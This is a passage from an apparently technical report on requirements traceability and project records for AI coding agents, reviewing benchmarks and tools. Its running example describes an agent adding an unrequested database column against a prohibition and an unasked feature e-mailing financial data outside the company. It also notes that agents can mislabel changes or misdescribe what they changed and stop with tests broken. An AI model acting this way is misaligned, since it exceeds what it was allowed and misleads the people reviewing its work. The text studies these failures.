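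These figures make the decline look more dramatic than it is. An attempt ends at its first failure and all later rounds score zero, so the rate for any one task can only stay level or fall. Only five of the tasks have a tenth round, so the 7.7% is five successes among 65 agent-task pairings. Over half of all pairings failed in the first round, before there was any earlier work to damage. Between rounds 1 and 5, about 82% of the remaining pairings passed each further round, and even a constant failure rate of about 18% per round would produce a steep curve.

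A second measurement gives better evidence that the agents' earlier work holds them back. Shen and colleagues had the agents attempt the same rounds starting from a correct solution to all earlier rounds. Their success rate stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8, while it kept falling for agents that worked on their own code. Starting from the correct solution, agents could solve 57.0% of the rounds they had failed when working on their own code.

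Most failures at every level of ability involved a missed requirement. Among middle-ranking agents, 28.6% of failures involved code that still followed a requirement after a later one had replaced it, which an up-to-date list of requirements might prevent. Agents averaged 50.1 points on tasks that kept lasting requirements in project documents and about 21 on the others. The written records may explain the gap, but only four tasks had them, and those tasks may have been easier for other reasons.

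*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without any conversation history. At each stage of a project, called a checkpoint, the agent received only the new specification and the code it had already written. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model completed any of the 36 problems. Without the tests carried over from earlier checkpoints, GPT-5.5's rate was 28.1%. So at about half of the checkpoints where it met all the new requirements, it failed at least one test from an earlier checkpoint. Some of these failures may have occurred because the agent no longer had the earlier specifications, and others because it had never fixed old mistakes.

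The code also became harder to work with. Orlanski and colleagues measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. (A function's complexity here is its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its number of lines.) Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 public repositories. Agents told to avoid bloated code started with cleaner code, but the instructions mostly did not stop the decline and, on average, slightly reduced the number of correct checkpoints. Comparing the code with the spec would not reveal this problem unless the spec set requirements for code quality.

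Reminding a model of earlier requirements may not be enough. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six older models 542 small programming tasks and followed each with seven further requests, such as rejecting invalid input or speeding up the code. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks ended with fewer of the original tests passing than at the start. These were chat models writing short functions, not agents working on large projects, but the whole conversation stayed in view, so compaction did not cause the failures. In a sample of 384 failures, 55.7% came from new code that clashed with earlier code or requirements, and 21.1% from forgotten or half-remembered details. The most common clash was a new input check that rejected valid input.

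Ma and colleagues tried two remedies on two of the models. The first listed the earlier requests before each new one. The second ran the original tests after every change and, if the results got worse, gave the model its last working version and one more try. The table shows how far the average share of passing tests fell from the first request to the last.

| Remedy | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
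|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 points | 44.5 points |
| List of earlier requests | 11.1 points | 40.3 points |
| Tests after every change | 3.2 points | 28.8 points |

The reminder made little difference, but it only repeated what the model could already see, so restoring a rule that compaction has removed might still help. The experiment's design partly accounts for the advantage of testing, because the tests that triggered a second try also produced the final score. Outside such an experiment, testing protects only the requirements that somebody has written tests for. A test for R3 would compare the database structure before and after each change, and it would catch the new column whether the agent had lost the rule, overridden it or made a mistake.

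## Requirements traceability and what a trace link can reveal

Such a test would protect R3, but first somebody has to notice that it is missing. Traceability makes such gaps visible. Gotel and Finkelstein's definition covers a requirement's whole life, including later refinement, so a list of links made only on delivery day does not meet it.

*An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* attributes most traceability failures to weak links to a requirement's origins, and expresses doubt that any single solution would cover everything. Connecting a requirement to code and tests is a different job from finding out who asked for it.

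### Link types and the trace matrix

A bare link between R2 and a file shows only that the two are related somehow. Recording the type of link makes it more useful. Four types matter in the invoice project:

- **Satisfies** connects a piece of work to the requirement it carries out, such as the access check to R2.
- **Tests** connects a test to the requirement it checks.
- **Derives from** connects a requirement to its source, which may be a person, a reason or a broader requirement.
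- **Conflicts with** connects two items that cannot both stand, such as a new database column and R3.

A trace matrix is a table of these links, which anyone can read forwards from a requirement or backwards from a piece of work. Suppose the agent has made twelve changes to the invoice program, not counting tests, and has linked nine of them to a requirement:

| Requirement | Changes said to satisfy it | Tests |
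|---|---|---|
| R1: CSV file | C1, C2, C3, C4, C5, C6 | T1, T2 |
| R2: finance staff only | C7, C8, C9 | T3 |
| R3: database structure unchanged | none | none |
| R4: no new packages | none | T4 |
| No requirement | C10, C11, C12 | |

C1 to C4 collect a month of invoices and write the file. C5 adds the column that records which invoices the company has sent, and C6 fills it in. C7 to C9 restrict access. C10 e-mails the export to the outside accountants, C11 corrects a spelling mistake on another page, and C12 speeds up an old invoice search.

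Two figures summarise the matrix:

requirement coverage = requirements with at least one test ÷ all requirements = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

orphan rate = changes with no requirement ÷ all changes = 3 ÷ 12 = 25%

Coverage can also mean the share of requirements with linked code, which would be only 50% here because no code implements R3 or R4.

The matrix shows that R3 has no test and that nobody asked for C10 to C12. If the company lets its auditors run the export, the matrix also shows that C7, C8, C9 and T3 are the places to start. NASA's software engineering handbook gives similar reasons for using two-way matrices, including making sure that developers build everything in the requirements and nothing else.

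The orphan rate counts all orphans equally, so a harmless spelling correction weighs as much as C10, which sends financial data outside the company. The agent could also lower the rate to 17% by linking C10 to R1 on the grounds that the e-mail contains a CSV file.

A link doesn't show that the work satisfies the requirement, either. If T3 confirms that the export runs for a member of finance but never tries an account from another department, R2 still counts as covered. The matrix also doesn't show whether a requirement states what the principal meant. If the tax program rejects the dates in the file, finance can't use the export even when every link to R1 is correct.

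### Why prohibitions are hard to link

R3's row in the matrix is empty, and it would also be empty if the agent had obeyed R3. An empty row for R1 means work is missing, but R3's row should be empty when the agent complies. Linking R3 to every change that leaves the database alone would fill the matrix with useless links.

R4 is also a prohibition, but it has a test, T4, which compares the list of packages with the original list. R3 needs the same kind of test, along with a "derives from" link to the developer who asked for it and a "conflicts with" link to any change that breaks it. Someone has to look for the conflict to record that last link. The agent recorded C5 as work towards R1, so a reviewer who checks only the orphans will miss the column. Many projects define their database structure in a handful of files, so a team could attach R3 to those files and review every change to them,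 whichever requirement the change is linked to.

### Links made by hand and by construction

People can make links by comparing the requirements with the work. *TraceLLM* (2026) divides this work into three tasks: filling gaps in an existing set of links, connecting new items as a project grows, and creating a set from scratch. The invoice project has 48 possible pairs of requirements and changes, which someone could check in an afternoon. eTour, a tourism program that researchers use for testing, has 58 requirements and 116 code files, or 6,728 possible pairs.

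The work is also tedious and error-prone, and Cuddeback (2010) notes in *Automated Requirements Traceability* that teams often never produce a matrix or fail to maintain it as a result. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* that every change to the code can make some links out of date, and that teams often postpone or skip the updates.

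Links take less effort to create by construction, which means recording the requirement's number while doing the work. The agent puts "R2" in the description of each commit (a saved set of changes) and in the name of each test, and a simple program can then assemble the matrix. *ReqToCode* (2026) goes further and proposes building the links into the structure of the code.

specsmith, a tool for projects that use coding agents, shows what such a program can check. According to Layer1Labs' *Governance Model*, each requirement in specsmith has a number, and each test names the requirement it covers. The strict check reports an error and can block the build if a test refers to a requirement that does not exist. A requirement without a test produces only a warning, so R3 would not stop the work. None of the listed strict checks looks for code changes without a requirement, which means that C10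 would pass unnoticed.

Links by construction are only as reliable as whoever makes them. Banerjee and colleagues point out that code from AI agents usually comes without explicit links. The descriptions agents attach to their proposed changes also don't always match what they changed. If the agent wrongly writes "R1" beside the new column, a program that collects requirement numbers will copy the mistake into the matrix.

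### Recovering links automatically

Software can also propose links after the work is done. Early methods compared the words in a requirement with those in the code, and had trouble because the two often use different vocabularies. For example, "only finance staff" might appear in the code as a function called `checkRole`. *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) describes this limitation as inherent in text matching.

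Newer methods add a language model. LiSSA, which Fuchß and colleagues published in 2025, works in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each requirement and each code file into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. For each requirement, the program calculates the cosine similarity between its vector *a* and the vector *b* of every file: *a*·*b* ÷ (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖). The result is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction. The program keeps the 20 files with the highest scores.
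3. A language model receives the requirement with one of these files at a time and answers whether a trace link exists.
4. Every "yes" becomes a proposed link.

Hey and colleagues (2025) used the same design to link requirements to other requirements, such as a broad goal to the detailed statements that refine it, with four candidates for each.

Researchers judge the results against a set of links that people have marked as correct. Precision is the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of correct links that the tool proposes. If ten links exist and a tool proposes eight, six of them correct, its precision is 6 ÷ 8 = 75% and its recall is 6 ÷ 10 = 60%. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall, the F-score combines the two:

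F_β = (1 + β²)*PR* ÷ (β²*P* + *R*)

F1 weights precision and recall equally, while F2 gives more weight to recall. Traceability researchers often prefer F2 because a reviewer can reject a wrong link but may have to search the whole project to find a missing one.

The table combines results from two studies. Banerjee and colleagues tested links to code, and *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (Huang, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) examines links between requirements.

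| What the links connect | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and code, three public projects | LiSSA with GPT-4o | 27.8% | 51.0% |
| | LiSSA with GPT-5 | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| | GPT-5 reads all the code, favouring recall | 17.8% | 80.9% |
| | GPT-5 agents debate the links, favouring recall | 24.5% | 71.0% |
| Requirements and requirements, six public datasets | Hey and colleagues | 49.7% | 45.8% |
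| Requirements and requirements, industrial, text only | Replication of Hey and colleagues | 13.5% | 27.9% |
| Requirements and requirements, industrial, text and images | Huang and colleagues | 33.8% | 28.7% |

LiSSA's main weakness is its second step, the similarity search, because any file the search leaves out never reaches the language model. In the three projects, the search kept an average of only 59.5% of the correct links. One requirement in eTour describes how a tourist submits feedback about a site, and six files implement it. Retrieval methods find the two files whose wording resembles the requirement and miss the other four, although the files' code is connected.

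Banerjee and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 the entire codebase. With LiSSA's cautious prompt, recall rose to 50.4% at almost the same precision. A prompt that told the model to prefer false links to missing ones raised recall to 80.9%, but in eTour the model proposed 1,141 links, of which only 269 were correct. In the debate version, one agent argues for links, another argues against them, and a third decides after they respond to each other. Debate cut the eTour list to 797 links, of which 257 were correct. Its average F2 was 49.5% with the recall prompt and 50.8% with the cautious one, compared with 41.5% for LiSSA with GPT-5. The study used an August 2025 version of GPT-5, so current models may well do better.

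Scores are also lower outside the public test sets. Huang and colleagues worked with Japanese requirements from one industrial system, where 110 of the 171 test links involved an image, such as a diagram or screenshot. Their replication of Hey and colleagues' method could not read images and found 17 of the 61 links between texts. Their own version, which can read images, found 49 of the 171 links. Only one practitioner marked the correct links in each set of requirements, so some of the errors may be matters of opinion.

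In the car industry, *TVR* (2025) checks whether a system requirement correctly covers a stakeholder's requirement. *ReqToCode* gives its accuracy as 98.87%, a far higher figure. But judging a given pair is easier than searching a whole project, and TVR can consult similar pairs that engineers have already judged. Accuracy is also a poor measure for a search, because nearly all possible pairs are unrelated. A program that answered "no" to all 6,728 pairs in eTour would be right 95.4% of the time without finding any links.

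At these levels of recall and precision, recovered links are a weak basis for spotting orphan changes. A tool with 42% recall would find about four of the invoice project's nine links. The other five changes that the agent had linked to a requirement would then look like orphans, alongside the three real ones. A tool that favours recall could easily miss a real orphan, such as the e-mail feature, by giving it a false link.

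The problem is worse for prohibitions. The similarity search always returns the closest files, so for R3 it would probably return the ones that define the database. Huang and colleagues note that the simplest prompts are just questions about whether two items are related. A model could reasonably answer "yes" for a file that breaks R3, and a reader might take the link as evidence that the agent had obeyed R3. The same caution applies to the harness in *RepoTrace* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which gives coding agents predicted links before they change anything. Its records describe earlier analyses and do not prove that anyone has met a requirement.

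### People who check proposed links

The usual remedy is to have a person vet the proposals. *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, by Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, reports experiments from 2009 and 2010 that tested how well this works with 84 students. The students had about an hour to correct a matrix for a small program with 32 requirements and 17 tests. The researchers had agreed on 23 true links and varied the quality of the starting matrix. In the table, "high" means above 50%, and the changes are averages in percentage points.

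| Starting matrix | Students | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | +38.1 | +33.8 |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | +21.0 | −11.1 |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | −14.5 | +23.8 |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | −2.5 | −7.4 |

The students who received the best trace matrices made them slightly worse on average. No student recovered the true matrix, although every true link was found by at least one student. *Towards Overcoming Human Analyst Fallibility in the Requirements Tracing Process* (Cuddeback, Dekhtyar and colleagues, 2011) concludes that this should change how engineers design the whole tracing process, because better proposed links do not automatically lead to better final links.

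Most students ended with precision and recall between 50% and 70%, whatever the quality of the matrix they started with. A bad matrix has more room to improve, but that doesn't make it a better starting point. The students seem to have relied on their own moderately good judgment instead of the tool's results. Experience with tracing or software engineering made no significant difference. The 14 students who put the most effort into vetting the proposed links lost 24 points of recall on average, because they rejected many true links.

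The participants were students working on one small program, and their course credit did not depend on the quality of their answers. Professionals who know their own project may do better. But today's highest-recall methods have low precision, and students given lists with high recall and low precision removed many false links and some true ones. These methods also produce far longer lists. A reviewer of eTour would face hundreds of proposed links, compared with at most a few dozen true links in the experiment.

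### What audits of safety-critical projects found

Traceability is mandatory in some industries. DO-178C, the current standard for aviation software, and its predecessor DO-178B require links from requirements to design and code, with more detail for more critical software. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (2015), the summary of a research seminar, gives two reasons for such rules. Links can show directly that developers have dealt with a particular hazard, and their presence suggests that the developers followed good practice in general.

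Records were poor even where regulators expected links. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mader, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined ten submissions to the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices, and found nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to judge a product's safety in good time. *Traceability gap analysis for assessing the conformance of software traceability* (Rempel, Mäder and colleagues, 2015) modelled which items each guideline called for linking, then compared seven projects from the car, aviation, medical and space industries with the relevant model. None of the projects fully conformed.

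Some links were missing, some were redundant, and some connected items at an unhelpful level of detail, for instance a requirement to a whole document when only one paragraph mattered. According to the Schloss Dagstuhl summary, these defects made it very difficult to see why individual links existed in the medical submissions. The two audits covered only 17 projects and submissions, too few to show how common such defects are across these industries, and a gap in the links does not prove that a product is unsafe. Still, these teams had a stronger reason to keep good records than an ordinary software project has.

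The seminar's organisers saw the same causes that Gotel and colleagues had named two decades earlier: poor coordination, pressure to release products quickly, inadequate tools, and developers who saw little benefit in the links. Agents may help with the lack of tools and time by producing links with little effort, but they won't give developers a reason to check those links unless the links also help with the work.

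## Whether trace links improve the work

If the company lets its auditors run the export, the trace matrix can point a developer to the code she has to change, but she could also find that code by searching. Several experiments have measured how much such links affect people's work. The experiments on agents are newer, and it is harder to tell what caused their results.

### Experiments with human developers

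In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed asked 71 people to redo real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects. Half of the tasks came with trace links. The software company itemis gives the total as 461 solved tasks. On average, people with links worked 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions. The 50% is a relative increase, so if people without links had solved four tasks in ten correctly, people with links would have solved six.

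The participants sketched their solutions on paper, because Mäder and Egyed wanted to measure problem-solving rather than programming skill. The results cover only working out what to change and where. A real change also involves writing the code, running it and fixing what breaks. Links may save little time on those steps, so the 24% figure is probably too high for a whole job.

The researchers also supplied the links, so the experiment measured the benefit of having them but not the work of making them or keeping them current. A team that spends 100 hours a year on such tasks would save 24 hours at the measured rate. If it spent 30 hours on the links, it would lose time overall, though the extra correct solutions might still be worth it.

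In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability?*, Mäder and Egyed gave all 52 participants the same navigation tool but made links available for only half of the tasks, to separate the effect of the links from that of the tool. The links improved the quality of the changes and altered how people moved through the code, and nobody needed training to use them. The two experiments share authors and much of their design, and some people may have taken part in both, so it is safer not to count one as an independent replication of the other.

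*The Supportive Effect of Traceability Links in Change Impact Analysis* (Javed and Zdun, 2014), from the University of Vienna, provides independent support. It describes two experiments with 107 students in total, each using a different program for connecting services. All the students received the source code and three pages about the program's architecture, or how its main components fit together. A randomly chosen half also received lists of the classes (units of code) that carried out each component. Everyone then had 90 minutes to work out which parts of the program seven proposed changes would affect.

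Students with links missed fewer affected parts and named fewer wrong ones. The group without links had slightly more experience, so experience doesn't explain the result. The scorers did not know whose answers they were scoring. In an earlier experiment and a replication by the same research group, 108 participants answered questions about a program's architecture more accurately when they had links.

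The Vienna links ran from architecture to code rather than from requirements to code. They also contained part of the answer. For example, a list of the classes that make up traffic monitoring is a good start on working out which classes a change to it would affect. This is a fair test of correct links, since people use links to look things up, but it shows much less about links as flawed as those in the safety-critical projects.

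### Links in ordinary projects

Open-source projects provide evidence about links that developers made for their own use. *The Benefits of Traceability During Software Implementation* (Mäder, 2015) describes a follow-up study with Patrick Rempel on medium-sized and large projects. They measured how well the existing links supported a given development activity for each component of a program, and found that components with better links tended to have fewer defects. *Preventing Defects* (Rempel and Mäder, 2017) is a fuller study of how the completeness of links relates to software quality.

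Such a comparison cannot establish Mäder's claim that traceability "significantly affects" the defect rate. A careful developer may record more links and also make fewer mistakes, so the study cannot separate the effect of the links from that of the people who made them. A simple component is also easier to link, and less can go wrong in it. The study still complements the experiments because its links had the gaps and errors of everyday work.

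Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, reviewed the literature and surveyed practitioners about links to a requirement's origins. They found that the benefits depend strongly on the practitioners, their tasks and the project environment. For example, a newcomer to the invoice program may need a note about who asked for R3, while someone who has maintained the program for ten years has little use for one.

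An agent starts every session new to the project, which is one reason links might help agents more than people. But an agent can search a whole repository in minutes, so it gains less from a link that only saves it a search. Links help it most when the code does not contain the answer, as with the reason for R3.

### Telling an agent which code a request concerns

RepoTrace, the harness by Liu and colleagues, gives an agent predicted trace links before it changes anything. The idea came from failures on EvoCode-Bench, where agents extend their own programs over many rounds. In one failed round, the request concerned a single script, but the agent rewrote a shared file and lost an unrelated command. In another, the agent added a new field to the output without the code to fill it.

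Liu and colleagues compared the files that 12 models changed with the files in the human-written reference solutions to estimate how often agents work in the wrong place. In failed rounds after the first, 2,132 of 3,865 file changes (55.16%) were outside the reference solution's files.

The 55.16% figure needs some caution. A program can meet a requirement in several ways, so a change outside the reference files isn't necessarily wrong. Liu and colleagues also took the changes from logged commands without checking whether each command had worked. When they replayed a sample of 30 runs, the share was 34.29%, close to the 32.26% that the logs gave for the same runs but far below 55.16%. They also report the share only for failed rounds. If agents changed files outside the reference set just as often in rounds they passed, doing so would not explain the failures.

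RepoTrace goes through four steps each time a new request arrives:

1. It maps the repository. The map connects one file to another if the first imports code from the second or appears to call a function defined there. RepoTrace ranks the files with PageRank, a method originally designed to rank web pages by the links between them, and counts how many other files refer to each file. It also notes what has changed since the previous round.
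2. It extracts what Liu and colleagues call requirement entities. A language model receives the new request, the map and the records of earlier requests. It returns the files and functions that the request probably concerns, the behaviour that must hold afterwards, the earlier work that might break, and a one-sentence summary.
3. It adds a message to the request. The message lists earlier requirements with their files, the files this request probably concerns, and other code that depends on them. It also tells the agent to build and test the program after editing.
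4. It saves the map and the new record for the next round, before the agent begins.

If finance asked to let auditors run the export, the second step should name the files with the access check, and the message should remind the agent that the export must remain a CSV file. RepoTrace saves its record before the agent starts, so the record describes where the work was supposed to happen. If the agent then put the new check somewhere else, the next round's record would still name the original files, although the new map would include the agent's changes.

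The table shows the average share of rounds passed across the 26 tasks. An agent passes a round only if every test succeeds.

| Model and harness | Without RepoTrace | With RepoTrace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Terminus-2 | 14.14% | 36.39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Claude Code | 44.65% | 54.87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.19% | 36.18% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 23.42% | 28.33% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.87% | 11.36% |

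Two of the four models improved greatly, one a little and one not at all. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model has to be capable enough to use the guidance. The starting scores don't fit this explanation very well, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max began only about two points apart.

The choice of harness made a bigger difference than RepoTrace did. Without RepoTrace, the share of rounds DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed was 30 percentage points higher on Claude Code than on Terminus-2, a simpler harness. With RepoTrace, the number of tasks that passed the last round, when the tests cover everything still required, rose from three to nine on Terminus-2 but only from 11 to 12 on Claude Code. Some of what RepoTrace adds on Terminus-2 may therefore be help that a better harness already provides.

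RepoTrace protected earlier work. On Terminus-2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average pass rate on tests from previous rounds rose from 57.06% to 89.46%, so the share of failing tests fell by about three quarters, from 42.94% to 10.54%. The paper reports a 56.78% reduction in regression errors, but that number is the relative rise in the pass rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also processed 28% less input text, perhaps because it searched less, but MiniMax-M3's input roughly doubled.

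None of these gains can be credited to requirement links alone, because the message also contains a description of the code's structure, an instruction to leave unrelated parts alone, and advice to build and test. Liu and colleagues did not measure the effect of each element separately. The advice to test could matter a great deal, since in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, running the old tests after every change helped much more than a list of earlier requests.

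On Terminus-2, RepoTrace was ahead from the first round, when there were no earlier requirements to record, so the requirement history cannot account for the whole advantage. The gap was wider in rounds 2 to 7. The history may explain the wider gap, but agents that did better in the first round also had better code to build on.

The second detail comes from JobForge, a task in which agents build a command-line tool. Round 6 added a command for scheduling jobs, and round 7 added one for finding the longest chain of dependent jobs. Without RepoTrace, the agent broke the scheduling command while adding the new one, but with RepoTrace it kept both working. The map in that round's message listed 13 files and no connections between them, so the agent could hardly have learned about side effects from it. The message also included the scheduling requirement, the files it concerned and an instruction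 to keep everything from earlier rounds working. The requirement history is therefore a more likely explanation than the map, but this is a single pair of runs, and the instruction alone might have been enough.

### Requests that arrive piece by piece

Each round in EvoCode-Bench adds a definite new requirement, but many real requests take shape gradually. In *When the Specification Emerges*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured how much this hurts an agent's work. They broke the methods in 20 machine-learning papers into 371 parts that someone could check in the code. For each paper, a language model then wrote about 60 requests that revealed the method little by little to an agent that was not shown the paper. In the comparison runs, the agent received the whole paper at the start.

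Yan and colleagues call the resulting loss SLUMP. For a measure of faithfulness *F*:

SLUMP = *F*(full design at the start) − *F*(design revealed gradually)

A positive result means the gradual version produced a less faithful program. The researchers used two measures. For the first, a language model scored each of the 371 parts from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful to the design), and its scores matched those of two human judges in 87% and 92% of a checked sample. The second measure is the share of functions and classes from separately built modules that the finished program uses. The combined score divides the first measure by 4, then gives both equal weight.

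| Agent and condition | Faithfulness of parts (0–4) | Reuse of earlier modules (0–1) | Combined score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, full design at the start | 3.031 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Claude Code, gradual | 2.718 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Codex, full design at the start | 3.245 | 0.289 | 0.550 |
| Codex, gradual | 3.242 | 0.148 | 0.479 |

Claude Code was less faithful on both measures when requests came gradually, while Codex built the parts almost equally well either way. But gradual requests left about half as much of both agents' earlier work connected to the final program. Missing information explains little of this, because an agent could have inferred 358 of the 371 parts from the requests it received.

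In one task, the agent built a module that updated three kinds of data, as requested, but the final program bypassed the module and dropped one of the updates. The agents' own tests rarely revealed this kind of loss. In the invoice project, the agent might write a proper access check in its second session, then build an export page in its fifth that never calls the check. The trace link from R2 to the check would still be there, and the check would still be correct, but anyone could run the export.

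Yan and colleagues tried to reduce the loss with ProjectGuard, an external record of the project. One part of the record stores designs, decisions and the evidence behind them, each in its own text file, with a table of the relations between them. This part gives what the user has asked for and what is already accepted in the project priority over everything the agent has proposed. The other part lists the existing files, functions and classes, and ProjectGuard updates it from the code. Before each request, a model uses both parts to write a short brief for the agent. If the context window is nearly full, ProjectGuard can start a new session and give the agent the record.

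On Claude Code, ProjectGuard raised the average faithfulness score from 2.718 to 3.000. Compared with the score for agents that had the full design from the start, this recovers 90% of the loss:

(3.000 − 2.718) ÷ (3.031 − 2.718) = 0.282 ÷ 0.313 = 90%

The number of fully faithful parts rose from 118 to 181, and the number of missing or wrong ones fell from 72 to 49. The 90% figure is a poor guide to any single project. When Yan and colleagues calculated the recovery for each paper separately, the mean was 51% and the median 35%. Neither average is ideal, because papers with hardly any loss to recover produce extreme percentages. Three papers did worse with the record than without it. Codex had almost no loss on this measure, and ProjectGuard made little difference there, but reuse of earlier modules improved on 15 of the 19 papers where the researchers could compare it.

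These results suggest that a good record can make up for much of what a principal left unsaid at the start, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts of ProjectGuard are necessary or how it compares with other kinds of memory. On Claude Code, the record grew to an average of 390 kilobytes, about as much text as a novel. An agent can search a record of that size, but a head of finance is unlikely to read it to check whether the agent understood the request.

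### What happens when one part is removed

Researchers can find out what a record contributes by removing it and leaving the rest of the system in place. *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this. Its system has separate agents for clarifying the requirements, designing the program, writing the code and testing it. A fifth agent, the Validator, builds a graph of links from requirements to design and from design to code, looks for missing links, and sends the gaps back to the design or coding agent.

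Chen and colleagues removed each agent in turn while the system worked on the requirements of eTour, the tourism program. They measured semantic coverage and the success rate. Semantic coverage is the share of test cases whose described behaviour a language model finds in the code, and the success rate is the share whose behaviour also works when someone runs the code. Without the Validator, semantic coverage fell from 54.78% to 39.91%, the largest drop for any agent. Without the Tester, the success rate fell from 47.19% to 13.9%. Finding missing links seems to help an agent notice what it has left out, but tests do more to make the code work.

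The Validator also triggers up to three rounds of repairs, so removing it takes away both the links and those chances to improve the program. A fair comparison would keep an agent that reviews the work equally often but has no graph. The underlying model, DeepSeek-V3.2, is now old. The system also built each program from a complete set of requirements, so the experiment did not test whether links survive months of changes.

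TraceDev's links are also fairly weak evidence. The Validator checks the connection between design and code by looking for the named class or function, which confirms that it exists but not that it meets the requirement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong link may prompt unnecessary changes, and they limit the number of repairs partly for this reason. If a prohibition such as R3 entered the graph as a requirement with no matching design or code, the Validator would probably report it as missing and ask another agent to build something for it.

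*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of record. Claude Sonnet 5 kept notes on its current problem, its findings and decisions, related files, and methods that had failed. The harness reminds the agent to update the notes, searches for code, tests and documents that a change might affect, and returns a short brief as the work continues. The researchers found improvements over ordinary Claude Code in all three settings they tested.

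The improvements had drawbacks. In ChainSWE, which gives an agent a series of related bugs in one repository, the share of bugs fixed rose from 35.1% to 39.5%. But the number of regressions (tests that passed before the agent's changes and failed afterwards) also rose, from 16 to 23, and the work took 28% longer. LongHorizon-Harness, a more elaborate system with separate managing and auditing agents, fixed only 32.5% of the bugs and caused 47 regressions.

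A second benchmark checks whether an agent that reorganises existing code also updates everything the change affects. The pass rate on these checks rose from 87.0% to 95.4%. All the gain came from documentation and import statements, the lines that connect one file to another. The agent was no better at updating code that calls a changed function.

The case studies show that such notes can help, but don't always. While fixing a bug in a program that translates database queries, ordinary Claude Code ran the relevant tests, saw them pass and stopped, although its change had broken ten other tests. With StateHarness, the agent first made a similar change. Its notes recorded that related tests had passed earlier, and the harness prompted it to run them again. One now failed, so the agent replaced its broad change with a narrower one that broke nothing. In another task, the agent noted that its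 result missed the required target and that more work might be needed, but finished without doing it.

Like RepoTrace, StateHarness combines records with code search and instructions to test, and Zou and colleagues did not evaluate the parts separately. Its records also document the work more closely than they document the request. The template has no separate field for the goal, although the agent may add it as a decision. An agent could therefore record the new database column and every file that uses it without linking the column to R3.

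### The missing comparison

People do better when they have correct trace links, and most of the agents tested do better when software or the agents themselves maintain a description of the project as it proceeds. The experiments with people isolate the effect of links fairly well but leave out the work of making and updating them. None of the experiments with agents isolates the effect of links, though they do include the work of keeping the records.

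An experiment that did both would give the same model the same series of changes to a project, with the same instructions to test and the same number of attempts. Only the record would vary:

| Version | What the agent receives with each request |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing further |
| B | A list of all requirements still in force |
| C | The same list, with correct links to code and tests |
| D | The same list, with links that the agent makes and updates itself |
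| E | The same list, with some links pointing to the wrong files |

Comparing A with B would show how much restating the requirements helps, and comparing B with C would show how much the links help. If C did much better than D, agents would benefit from links but could not yet be trusted to maintain them. Version E matters because recovered links are often wrong, and an agent that follows a wrong link may do more damage than one that searches for itself.

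The outcome measures should include the number of tests passed, the time and text spent on the record, and the number of broken prohibitions. Broken prohibitions matter because version C might do much better than B on R1 and R2 but no better on R3, which has no code to link to when the agent obeys it.

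## Written specifications and project records for agents

Without such an experiment, developers of tens of thousands of public projects already keep the request in files that the agent reads when it starts work, much like the list of requirements in version B. In the invoice project, R1 to R4 would be in the repository beside the code, where every new session could read them.

In spec-driven development, a developer and an agent write a specification, and the agent then works from it. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) distinguishes three levels of rigour, called spec-first, spec-anchored and spec-as-source. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) explains how they differ. A spec-first team uses the spec to produce the first version and then discards it, while a spec-anchored team keeps it consistent with the code for the life of the program. With spec-as-source, people edit only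 the spec, and a tool generates the code from it. A spec-first document can guide work on the invoice export for a few weeks, but a developer who finds an unexpected column next year will have no spec to consult.

### Three tools and the files they produce

The best-known tools are GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec. All three divide the request into a series of short text documents, starting with what the program should do and ending with a list of tasks. Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub, describes Spec Kit's sequence as turning requirements into plans, tasks and validation steps.

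The table draws on the tool documentation that Agarwal and colleagues compared and on the summary by Claudino and colleagues. The word counts come from public repositories.

| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, in order | Spec, plan, tasks | Requirements, design, tasks | Proposal, change specs, design, tasks |
| What one spec covers | One requested change | One feature | One lasting part of the system, with separate specs for each change |
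| Who moves the work on | The user starts each step | The user approves each phase | No approval required |
| What happens to the spec afterwards | The team decides | The team updates it when requirements change | The tool merges the change into the lasting spec |
| Check of code against spec | On request | Optional tests derived from the requirements | On request |
| Median length | 1,286 words | 877 words | 527 words for lasting specs |

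Spec Kit also has a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to the whole project. R4, the ban on new packages, could go there if the company wants the ban to cover all future work.

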